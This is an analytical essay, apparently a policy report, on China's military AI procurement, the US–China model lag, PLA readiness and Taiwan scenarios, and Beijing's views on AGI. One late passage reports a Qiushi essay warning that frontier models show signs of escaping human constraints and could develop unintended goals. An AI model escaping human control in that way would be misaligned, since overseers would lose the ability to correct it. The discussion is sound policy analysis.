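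Drones need AI most when the defender jams their radio links. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology described shrinking an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video and help choose targets with its communications cut. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) draws on more than 80 papers and patents, including that one. In another, a small target-recognition model ran on tactical hardware during simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Models like these have to be far from the frontier because a cheap drone can't carry or power a large computer.

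The PLA has also sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, far enough to reach Taiwan from the mainland. Controlling that many aircraft takes more than a good AI model. In *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul point out that in Ukraine, training operators quickly and keeping drones from destroying friendly ones matter as much as the drones' technical abilities.

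AI could help logistics planners decide which units to load first, which port to use and which engine to repair before it fails. If better scheduling cut each ship's round trip by 10%, the same fleet could deliver about 11% more in the same time. Losing one ship in ten would cancel that gain, and bad records could too. Jones and colleagues list fabricated logistics and maintenance records among the possible effects of corruption in the PLA, and a planning model that relied on them would schedule ships that can't sail.

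A lag of months matters most in cyber operations, where defenders are constantly fixing flaws. Kimi K3 did badly at hacking, but Zhipu (Z.ai)'s latest open-weight model has done much better. In September, an American developer reported that it could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The committee concludes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The warning is fair, but the result doesn't show that China has caught up, because Mythos Preview had appeared five months earlier and the organisations with access to it had those months to repair their software.

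Attackers don't need the best AI model to breach weaker targets. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Similar attacks on Taiwanese ports or power companies could support a quarantine. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI also makes Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish, which would make them more attractive as a form of pressure short of war.

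The PLA wants systems that combine news, social media, business data and military intelligence, forecast events, and suggest to commanders how to allocate forces. Unlike code, which developers can test by running it, a forecast of a war over Taiwan can't be checked against a right answer. An opponent could also mislead systems that rely on public data. Bresnick and colleagues warn that flooding social media with false signals or disrupting commercial satellite images, for example, could cause unintended escalation.

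### What the PLA has ordered, tested and fielded

A tender shows that part of the PLA wants a system, and a contract shows that it has found a supplier. Neither shows that troops use the system, or that it would keep working against an enemy who jams and deceives it.

The tenders suggest much small-scale experimentation. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, and many of the orders had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* covers the same two years and counts 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organisations, nearly four in five of which won only one. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing ties to the PLA still lead, but the PLA is also buying from many newcomers.

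Bresnick and colleagues think China is using the AI that is already available and betting that small improvements will add up. They argue that even failed prototypes will help the PLA learn faster. They also write that it "is delivering", citing its development of drone swarms that can identify, track and jointly attack a target. They are more cautious in their CSET study, where they say they can't tell from the tenders which projects produced workable systems and have no information on how well any of them perform. That caution seems right, since their evidence is mainly procurement documents.

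The PLA took an interest in DeepSeek within two months of R1's release. By March 2025, a unit in Anhui wanted a cyber range, or training network, that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also describes requests for DeepSeek to help control unmanned vehicles in groups, analyse flight paths and produce propaganda. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which export controls bar from sale to China, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on infrared and electromagnetic signatures.

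Open-weight models suit armed forces because a unit can run them on a network with no connection to the internet. One PLA notice required DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to work entirely offline, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The PLA can therefore start testing such a model as soon as its developer publishes it.

The scale of this use is much less clear. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents naming DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. It also mentioned pilot projects. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. The congressional committees whose findings IANS describes identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Secret projects wouldn't appear in public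 notices, so the true scale could be much larger.

The evidence that China can build drones and robots is firmer. The Chinese company DJI sold so many cheap drones in the United States that they became standard equipment for police departments, farmers and power companies. The PLA has sought DJI drones and Unitree robotic dogs, and is asking for large numbers of small, cheap drones. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous jets designed to fly beside piloted aircraft. But a parade doesn't show how many of these the PLA has or whether they work together, and a drone that works well for filming crops may be easy to jam.

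Some systems are past the experimental stage. Bresnick and colleagues write that Chinese officers and soldiers use AI to simulate battlefields in training, and that Beijing has deployed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space to monitor undersea activity. A senior aircraft designer told Chinese media that his team used DeepSeek in its research. These uses could make the PLA stronger over time, but they are a long way from AI that directs strikes in a war.

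### From a new model to a usable capability

Armed forces fight with the AI they have fielded, which may be years older than the best model available. For a system entering service,

age of its AI = model lag + time to field it

where the age is measured from the first appearance of that level of ability in a leading model. Suppose that Chinese models are six months behind and that the American armed forces take 24 months to field a new one. If the PLA takes 12 months, its newest systems will use AI that is 18 months old, compared with 24 months for the Americans. If it takes 36 months, its AI will be 42 months old. These times are invented, but they show that the speed of fielding can easily matter more than the lag between the two countries' models.

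The PLA first has to adapt a model to military data. Chatbots learn from the internet, which contains few classified images of weapons or recordings of particular radars. Bresnick and colleagues say the PLA lacks many such datasets, partly because it has little combat experience. Distilling an American chatbot wouldn't provide them. The PLA can collect some of what it needs in peacetime by watching American and Taiwanese ships and aircraft, but an opponent may keep its wartime radar settings and tactics hidden until fighting starts.

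Security rules cause further delay. A PLA intelligence and cyber unit wanted to use AI on sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. Its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code and trained a domestic model on the summaries. They could then run the domestic model inside military networks. They published this work in 2025, more than two years after GPT-3.5's public release.

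Testing has to show that a system works in bad conditions. Chinese defence researchers have reported that DeepSeek models respond at uneven speeds and that results are hard to reproduce when networks are under stress. Researchers at a PLA artillery and air defence academy judged DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms. A more compact version reasoned less well and sometimes gave risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

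The researchers also worried about small test samples. If a targeting system makes no serious errors in *n* independent trials, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that makes no errors in 20 trials could still have a true error rate as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free trials, and the PLA would need to repeat many of them whenever it changed the model. If it replaced its models every six months, it might never finish testing any of them properly.

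Operators and commanders then have to learn when to trust the system, which is hard when a military commander and a political commissar share command, as they do in PLA units. Jones and colleagues think this arrangement could cause disagreement and slow decisions in combat. If the two officers argue at length over a plan, using AI to produce it in seconds saves little time.

The PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, says that humans must stay in charge. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) draws on a search of more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles published since 2018. The number saying that human commanders must have the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a faster increase than in the newspaper's coverage of AI as a whole. Lim notes that the newspaper shows the PLA's official position, not what individual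 officers believe. In a crisis, a nervous commander might follow an AI system's advice because that decision would be easier to defend afterwards.

Chinese experts have worried about these problems for years. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles that officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. It found that Chinese defence scholars saw AI as a unique opportunity to catch up with or overtake the United States militarily, but many feared that the PLA was behind in both developing and fielding it. The quick trials of the past few years may have reduced that gap, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

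### The purges and the lack of combat experience

China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. In January 2026 its defence ministry announced investigations of two members of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Lim describes the two, vice chairman Zhang Youxia and chief of joint staff Liu Zhenli, as the last men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remained, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

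The removals could reduce readiness. New commanders need time to learn how their units work together, which is especially important in a landing that combines ships, aircraft, missiles and ground forces. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may avoid taking the initiative or reporting bad news. Jones and colleagues also question whether the PLA is choosing replacements for their military skill or their political loyalty.

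But the purges haven't stopped the PLA's modernisation. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, describes the PLA as disrupted but still advancing towards its 2027 goal. Removing corrupt officials could also eventually improve its equipment, if their successors are more honest.

Lim connects the purges with the PLA's enthusiasm for AI. He thinks Xi doesn't fully trust his commanders' competence and hopes machines can make up for their weaknesses. Probasco and colleagues likewise find that the PLA values decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This could work for routine tasks, such as comparing supply plans. It is riskier in unusual situations, where experience matters most, because an inexperienced officer is less likely to notice that the software is wrong. Simulated battles give officers practice, but they also reproduce any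 false assumptions the designers made about the enemy.

Waiting could help the PLA even without better AI, because it would give new commanders time to settle in. How much it helps depends on whether the purges end.

### Does delay help the attacker or the defenders?

The strongest argument that delay favours China rests on its industrial capacity. China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States, according to a consultancy's report covered in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). It can build drones in great numbers close to Taiwan, while American forces have to bring most of theirs across the Pacific. AI that finds ships faster would be especially useful to China because it could then threaten the American fleet farther from Taiwan. If China fields adequate models sooner and in larger numbers than the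 United States, its position could improve even while its laboratories remain months behind.

American procurement also gives China a chance to gain an edge. CSET describes the government's approval process for new software as a major barrier to getting secure systems to troops quickly. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, a supply-chain risk, which effectively shut it out of government work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September.

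However, Bresnick and colleagues credit the United States with more computing power, technical talent and operational experience than China. US forces already use the Maven Smart System to identify targets and follow events on the battlefield, and another CSET study finds that decision-support AI is transforming how they operate. In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), CSET's Andrew Lohn argues that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit unless a country has a way to turn its lead into victory. This applies to both American frontier models and Chinese drones.

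Taiwan's best hope is that an invasion fleet has to cross open water and unload near a small number of suitable beaches, where the defenders can expect it. Ukraine, with almost no navy, used missiles and explosive sea drones to drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with thousands of drones in the air, on the surface and underwater, to delay an invasion until larger forces could respond. Jones and colleagues recommend faster production of cheap underwater drones in particular, because the PLA is bad at detecting things underwater.

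The number of drones matters as much as their accuracy in this kind of defence. If each drone independently has a chance *q* of disabling a ship, the ship gets past *n* drones with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The figures below are illustrative.

| Drones attacking each ship | Chance that each drone succeeds | Chance that the ship gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 36% |
| 20 | 10%, with better guidance | 12% |
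| 20 | 2.5%, with better Chinese defences | 60% |
| 40 | 2.5%, with better Chinese defences | 36% |

Better defences against drones help the Chinese fleet a great deal, but Taiwan's defenders can cancel the effect by doubling the number of drones. This is worthwhile as long as the extra drones cost much less than the ships and troops they threaten. But the drones must be in place before the war, because Chinese missiles could hit factories on the island and a blockade would stop most deliveries. China would also use its own drones to look for launchers and stockpiles before the fleet sailed.

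Taiwan is working on defences against missiles too. *China & Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (Ha, 2026, Institute for the Study of War) describes a Taiwanese interceptor for hypersonic missiles that could be central to T-Dome, a proposed air defence system. The interceptor would have to work against very large salvoes to change the outcome, and China can add missiles and drones as Taiwan adds interceptors.

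In a blockade, the advantage of cheap weapons shifts to China. Taiwan and its partners would have to bring merchant ships through waters full of Chinese sensors and drones, and China would need to sink only a few to frighten off shipping companies and insurers. Escorts and defensive drones could protect some convoys. Still, AI seems more likely to improve China's chances of cutting Taiwan off than its chances of landing an army there. Whether a blockade would make Taipei surrender depends more on fuel stocks, public morale and American help than on AI.

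Published war games give some idea of the current military balance. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a CSIS game, run 24 times, of a Chinese invasion set in 2026. In most runs Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. In *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, a RAND paper, Heath (2025) notes that Chinese forces often inflict punishing losses on American forces in simulated wars over Taiwan. But he doubts that the PLA could use its weapons so well in a real war, because it exists mainly to keep the Communist Party in power. China's exercises around Taiwan can't resolve that doubt, because the forces taking part don't come under fire.

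None of these results shows how AI would change the odds by the 2030s. In the two-date model, a leadership that already found an attack worthwhile needed its chance of success to rise from 60% to about 67% to justify waiting. AI might provide that if the PLA fielded it quickly and the defenders didn't, but if both sides improved, the net effect on a landing's chance of success could just as well be negative. The outcome of the CSIS game depended more on whether American forces joined at once (China won when Taiwan fought alone), whether they could fly from bases in Japan, and how many long-range anti-ship missiles they had.

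## What Chinese leaders expect from the AI competition

China's leaders want the country to lead the world in AI, but they have published no forecast of when it will catch up with the United States. They are concentrating on spreading useful AI through the economy and replacing foreign chips. These policies don't reveal whether they expect to catch up, because both make sense either way. AGI and its dangers have received more attention in Party publications and among Chinese developers since 2025, but the main official texts still don't describe AGI as giving a lasting advantage to the first country that reaches it.

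### How to weigh the evidence

The best evidence would be what Xi and his colleagues tell each other about AI, but almost none of this is public, so outsiders have to infer the leaders' expectations from indirect evidence.

| Evidence | What is public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private deliberation | Almost nothing | Outsiders see only official summaries |
| Authoritative texts | Plans, Xi's speeches, Party journals | Leaders use them to motivate officials and impress foreigners |
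| Costly choices | Limits on Nvidia purchases, chip funding, data-centre spending | Different beliefs can lead to the same choice |
| Scholars and executives | Many interviews and essays | They don't make policy, and some want investment or subsidies |

Authoritative texts matter because the leadership approves the wording and officials across the country have to act on it. But the goals in them don't necessarily show what leaders expect to happen, since a government may set an ambitious goal because it fears falling behind.

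Costly choices are harder to fake. How much they reveal depends on Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × P(choice, if leaders expect to catch up) / P(choice, if they don't)

Suppose an observer thinks China's leaders are equally likely to be confident or doubtful about the AI competition. The observer also thinks there is a 60% chance that confident leaders would restrict purchases of Nvidia chips, and a 50% chance that doubtful leaders would. Confident leaders are then 1.2 times as likely to impose restrictions, so seeing them should raise the observer's probability that the leaders are confident from 50% to only about 55%. The probability would rise to 80% only if confident leaders were four times as likely as doubtful ones to impose them. A sacrifice is therefore strong evidence of confidence only if doubtful leaders would have been much less likely to make it.

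### Plans and speeches

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. It called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also aimed to "build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI", as quoted in *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs essay on Chinese industrial policy. Reproducing American models a few months later falls short of Beijing's stated ambition to lead. But the plan is poor evidence of what leaders expect today, because it came out five years before ChatGPT and the first American controls on AI chips.

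The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to integrate AI into six broad areas, including science, industry and government, with adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. According to American Affairs, the text mentions neither the United States nor competition. China could meet these targets even if its models stayed six months behind American ones, so the targets aren't evidence that Beijing expects to close the gap.

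In March 2026 the National People's Congress approved the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. It mentions AI more than 50 times, nearly five times as often as the 2021 plan did. Its most competitive phrase, "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications", is about using AI. But the plan also calls for faster breakthroughs in fundamental theory and core technologies, and for "extraordinary measures" against foreign controls on semiconductors. The call for breakthroughs in theory suggests that China's leaders are not content to copy others indefinitely.

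Xi has talked more about self-reliance than about winning. When the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI in April 2025, he called for self-reliance and for progress in high-end chips and basic software. He also told officials to recognise the gaps and redouble their efforts, according to the official account. He was admitting that China was behind, and he seems to have thought effort could reduce the gap, though China could become self-reliant without chips as good as Nvidia's.

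In July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech about shared benefits, safety and global governance. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article for the state-run Global Times, describes the speech, then praises Kimi K3 as the world's largest open model. This shows pride in Chinese models, but an article for foreign readers would be unlikely to dwell on doubts about them.

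### Useful applications or AGI?

Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers aren't trying to achieve AGI. He thinks they see AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve many sectors, from factories and drug discovery to schools and government offices. He says China is running several races at once, as its developers try to get more out of limited computing power, its companies compete for users, and its manufacturers put AI into cars, drones and robots.

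Chan said that if the AI competition depended only on computing power and a race to AGI, the United States would have the decisive advantage. Chinese leaders who agree with him could still be optimistic, because they care more about competitions in which China's factories and supply chains are an advantage. They might feel able to wait on Taiwan even if they don't expect parity in frontier models.

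Chan attributes this approach partly to necessity. Chinese developers lack large-scale computing power and capital, and a government in that position may persuade itself that applications matter most. In an essay quoted in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab similarly suspects that each country's view of AI's future reflects its own resources, since China has strong manufacturing but a shortage of chips, while the United States has plenty of chips but less manufacturing.

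Official language doesn't make clear whether AGI is a goal, because the Chinese term for it can also mean "general-purpose AI". High Capacity, Chan's newsletter, describes a Beijing city policy on the subject that offers the usual support for computing, data and applications, with no expectation of radical change in society. Translating every use of the term as "AGI" makes the government seem much more ambitious.

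The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite, that a meeting at the industry ministry in June 2025 and the AI Plus policy two months later tied frontier models to national milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In its account, applications and AGI reinforce each other because AI in factories produces data and income for better models, which then improve the factories. That is economically plausible, but tying frontier models to industrial targets doesn't show that officials expect machines to match people at most cognitive tasks.

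Robots make it even harder to separate applied AI from the pursuit of AGI. *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), argues that Beijing believes AI dominance will come from systems that can act by themselves in the physical world. *China's Embodied AI*, from CSET (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), goes further and describes robots, drones and vehicles as a Chinese path to AGI, because some Chinese researchers doubt that language models can get there alone. If so, some of what Chan counts as applied AI could also be a bet on reaching AGI by a different route. Leaders who made that bet might not consider themselves behind, regardless of how Chinese chatbots rank.

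Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tries to reconcile these views in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026). He applies four "lenses", or interpretations, to whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. He finds that no single lens is enough, and that China's approach is best understood as a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and Stokes thinks it might never do so.

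One would expect a mixture from a system with many ministries, provinces and companies. American Affairs likewise concludes that the central government hasn't settled on one approach and is supporting several. There may therefore be no single Chinese expectation for outsiders to discover. Xi could still decide the matter quickly if he came to a firm view.

Stokes also argues that building AGI wouldn't automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power and influence at a reasonable cost. Chinese leaders who agree have less to fear from an American breakthrough. Stokes advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, so he evidently considers fast following workable for the United States too.

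### Choices that cost something

Beijing has made several choices that cost China money or computing power. Each has a confident explanation and at least one other.

| Choice | If leaders expect to catch up | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting purchases of Nvidia chips | Chinese chips will soon be good enough and need customers now | Fear that Washington will cut off supplies again, worries about security |
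| Funding domestic chipmaking | The effort will succeed | China needs its own chips even if they stay inferior |
| Spending much less than US companies on data centres | Following is cheaper than leading | Too little capital, too few chips, doubt that AGI is near |
| Letting companies publish their best models | The lead will come from using AI widely | Companies want users, and officials don't see the models as strategic secrets |

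**Nvidia chips** 
Chinese companies need approval from both Beijing and Washington to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin's article for the Asia Society, cites remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia still hadn't sold them any months after Washington loosened its export controls. If China turned away 900,000 H200s, it would give up slightly more computing power than all the chips Huawei is estimated to make in 2026 would provide.

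A confident government might accept that loss to help its own chipmakers. If Chinese developers could freely buy H200s, fewer would adapt their software to Huawei's chips, and Huawei would have less income and experience. According to figures Chan cites, Chinese suppliers had 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had 90% or more before 2023. Beijing could easily conclude from this that protecting its chipmakers works.

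Fear of dependence explains the restrictions at least as well. After the ban on the H800, a developer that built its systems around the H200 had reason to fear losing that chip too. Chinese leaders could fear dependence and still expect Huawei to stay years behind.

Beijing also hasn't decided to do without foreign chips. It chose an approval system, which it can relax, and Chinese companies kept renting Nvidia hardware abroad. American Affairs reports that the city of Beijing refunds 40% of the cost of Chinese-made computing power and 30% of the cost of foreign computing power. After the refund, one million yuan's worth of computing power costs 600,000 yuan if the chips are Chinese and 700,000 if they are foreign, so foreign chips are still the better deal if they do at least 17% more work for the same price before the refund. The subsidy for foreign computing power suggests that the city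 government isn't certain domestic chips are good enough.

**Domestic chipmaking.** China has tried to build a semiconductor industry for decades, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading in all major segments by 2030. Chan compares the current effort to the Manhattan Project. He says it accelerated because of the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei and on sales of ASML's most advanced machines, and the Biden administration's chip controls of 2022 and 2023.

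The timing suggests that fear of losing access to foreign chips drove China's push for self-sufficiency. Chinese leaders already wanted a chip industry, but they made self-sufficiency urgent after foreigners cut them off. They would probably have done so even if they doubted they could match TSMC, because mediocre chips are better than none for a country that can't buy the best ones.

The chip programme is better evidence of how long the leaders expect the competition to last. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. If Beijing believed that AGI would decide the competition by 2028, it would gain little from machines that enter use in the 2030s, and would do better to buy every foreign chip it could get. Its choices fit a belief in a long competition, though a cautious government might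 also fund slow projects in case its main expectation proved wrong.

**Data centres.** Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, roughly 4.5 times Alibaba's planned annual spending. As of April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year. *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan's Brookings article, cites a projection of more than $2.8 trillion in American spending on AI computing by 2029.

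Chinese start-ups have much less access to capital than their American competitors, and export controls limit what they can buy with the money they have. They would spend more if they could, so their low spending isn't evidence that they are content to follow while American companies pay for expensive experiments. Corporate budgets also reflect managers' expectations about earnings more than Xi's beliefs about AI.

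The government's spending is a better guide to its beliefs. The National AI Industry Investment Fund has 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), about a tenth of Microsoft's spending in 2025. The Bank of China has announced plans to provide one trillion yuan for AI, from chips to applications, and AI-controlled robots are a key target of a separate $138 billion national venture capital fund. These sums are large, but they are spread over many companies and purposes. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, pays companies one million yuan for making a model open source and five million for products that can be used in manufacturing and heavy industry.

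This pattern of spending is evidence that China's leaders don't see AGI as imminent and decisive. If they did, they could direct far more money and chips to one or two laboratories. *American Affairs* notes that nobody has yet seen Chinese industrial policy devoted to a single AI strategy. Shortages keep China from matching American spending, but they don't explain why it spreads its limited resources so widely.

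**Open models.** China lets companies publish Kimi K3 and similar models for Americans to download, although a government that thought frontier models could decide a war would have a strong reason to keep them secret. Graylin attributes open publication to commercial competition rather than national strategy, since Alibaba wanted cloud customers and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. But he adds that the state can direct companies when it believes vital interests are at stake. It hasn't stopped publication, which suggests that officials don't yet see these particular models as vital, though they might treat much stronger ones differently.

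### What executives admit

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Huawei have both admitted to a shortage of chips, and Z.ai's Tang Jie has said that the gap with the United States may be widening. All of them have commercial reasons to say so, since a shortage helps justify subsidies and, in Huawei's case, suggests that customers want its product. But their statements agree with independent estimates of Chinese chip production, so there is little reason to doubt them.

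Leaders almost certainly know about the chip shortage. Xi met Liang in 2025, and ministries that approve chip purchases must hear from companies that want more. Leaders may still consider the shortage temporary. In an essay published by a Chinese reading society in September 2026, Zhou Li wrote that the gap between Chinese and American frontier models kept narrowing, citing recent models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. He also reported a common view in the industry that electricity, not chips, had become the hard limit on computing power. Such a limit would suit China, which has plenty of electricity, but this view describes American companies' difficulties better than Huawei's.

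Public optimism of this kind may reach the leadership more easily than bad news does. Officials have an incentive to report success in a technology that Xi has made a priority, and companies that depend on state support have an incentive to promise it. Leaders can also be unaware of real progress. According to Graylin, neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before it became famous in January 2025. Beijing's expectations may therefore be out of date, and could change abruptly when a success or failure becomes too public to miss.

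### Is Beijing starting to see AI as decisive?

Chinese developers increasingly talk about AI the way American ones do. In leaked remarks to investors in May 2026, Liang said that DeepSeek was devoted to building AGI, Thompson reports. Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026) reports that Tang called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, a critical route to AGI and warned of new risks for human oversight. In September, researchers from leading universities and technology companies published a five-stage plan for AI that improves without human intervention, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

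A developer that expects AI to improve itself has a reason to fear even a short lag, because the leader's advantage could grow with each round of improvement. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe. But he told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers, and that they expect American companies to solve the hard problems of safety and security and hope to build on the results. Chinese developers may therefore believe in AGI without believing that the first company to build it will gain a permanent advantage.

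Officials' views have changed less. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published a conversation with the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi about why superintelligence was attracting worldwide attention. In September, American AI leaders warned that the technology could destroy humanity, and China rejected the warnings as "fearmongering". Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argued that Beijing was more worried about people using AI to tear society apart.

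Two months later, on 16 November, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay on the global governance of AI. The essay, signed Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication.

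The warning takes up little of the essay, which also discusses faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity networks, and military command systems that leave less time for decisions and could escalate a conflict by mistake. Its recommendations include better warning systems, common technical standards, and cooperation that starts with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control but doesn't ask developers to slow down, and wants governments to leave companies reasonable room to experiment.

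Qing Yuan writes that AI is profoundly reshaping the balance of power between countries, and accuses unnamed governments of splitting the industry with export controls. Although the essay discusses an intelligence explosion, it never claims that the first country to develop superintelligence would dominate the others, or that China must get there first. Qing Yuan fears instead that AI might escape everyone's control, which is a reason to negotiate as well as to compete.

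The essay may also express only the view of its author or the journal. jacquesthibs notes that some readers doubt it marks a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers read the key term more loosely, as "intelligence burst". A change in Xi's speeches, or in how the state distributes chips and money, would be stronger evidence of a policy change.

The evidence suggests that Chinese officials increasingly see advanced AI as powerful and dangerous, but not yet as decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October, also concludes that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Sheehan told Thompson that China's leaders now care far more about AI than about any other technology, but that they judge each new development without assuming it leads to AGI. Leaders who think this way have less reason to panic about an American breakthrough,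 and could change their minds as evidence accumulates.

If Chinese leaders did come to see AI as decisive, they would be less willing to follow the United States at a slow pace. In the first example of the two-date model, if Beijing put the harm from an American lead in AGI at 100 instead of 40, waiting would be better only if the risk of losing the option to attack were below about 11%, rather than about 21%, even with the same odds in battle.

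Beijing would also have options short of war. It could buy the foreign chips it now restricts, concentrate computing power in a few laboratories, steal more research or seek limits on both countries' development. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi had agreed to pursue "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's account of the talks gave little detail. Graylin compares the two countries to hunters. The United States is chasing a stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares by using ordinary AI throughout its economy. In the standard stag hunt game, a hunter can't catch the stag alone. China's approach is safe if superintelligence also requires cooperation, but much riskier if American companies can reach it by themselves.

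## How much AI explains Beijing's patience over Taiwan

Chinese progress in AI probably explains only a small part of Beijing's patience over Taiwan. In 2021, more than three years before DeepSeek released R1, the Communist Party was already saying that time was on its side. US officials now attribute China's restraint mainly to disorder in the PLA and Beijing's hopes for Taiwan's 2028 presidential election. AI adds to Beijing's broader confidence that China is rising while the United States declines, and it could matter more if the other reasons to wait weaken after 2028.

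### The argument in "Why China Waits"

*Why China Waits* (Glaser and Hsiao, 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, makes the fullest case that Beijing is waiting by choice. Bonnie Glaser works at the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, and Amanda Hsiao at the consultancy Eurasia Group. They argue that China wants to lose as little as possible in unifying with Taiwan and expects to lose less if it waits. Once China is strong enough to deter American intervention, it might be able to make Taiwan give in without a full invasion. They say Beijing is confident that it can keep the island from becoming formally independent until then.

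Glaser and Hsiao mention AI in only one sentence of their argument, as an example of wider optimism that China can develop important technologies despite sanctions and export controls. They write that DeepSeek's success, at a fraction of American costs, made the Chinese state and investors more confident that China could eventually close the gap with the United States. They give more space to the 2025 trade war, when China answered Trump's tariffs with its own and restricted exports of rare-earth elements. Beijing concluded that this had quickly made Washington back down. Glaser and Hsiao don't claim that DeepSeek changed China's Taiwan policy or that Beijing expects AI to win a war.

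The essay also gives technological reasons for waiting that don't depend on Chinese progress in AI. Beijing is wary of using force while China trails the United States economically and technologically. In 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called for Taiwan to move 40% of its chip production to the United States. Remarks like this have raised hopes in China that Washington will lose interest in defending Taiwan once it needs fewer Taiwanese chips.

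Glaser and Hsiao quote Liu Guoshen, a professor at Xiamen University and a leading Chinese expert on Taiwan. At a forum in February 2026, he argued that American decline lets Beijing take its time, and warned against using "too much national strength on the Taiwan issue" for now. He wants China to settle the island's status over time through continued development. That development could include AI, but it could equally mean economic growth or a larger navy, and Liu doesn't single out any technology in the quoted remarks.

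### Other reasons for restraint

Glaser and Hsiao judge that a failed war could cost China trillions of dollars, isolate it and cause unrest that threatens the regime. US intelligence agencies expect a long war to bring unprecedented economic costs for China, the United States and the world, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Even a successful invasion would leave Beijing governing a hostile population. The Lowy Institute's *After Annexation* finds that Chinese scholars persistently worry about whether the Party could make its rule over Taiwan legitimate and sustain it.

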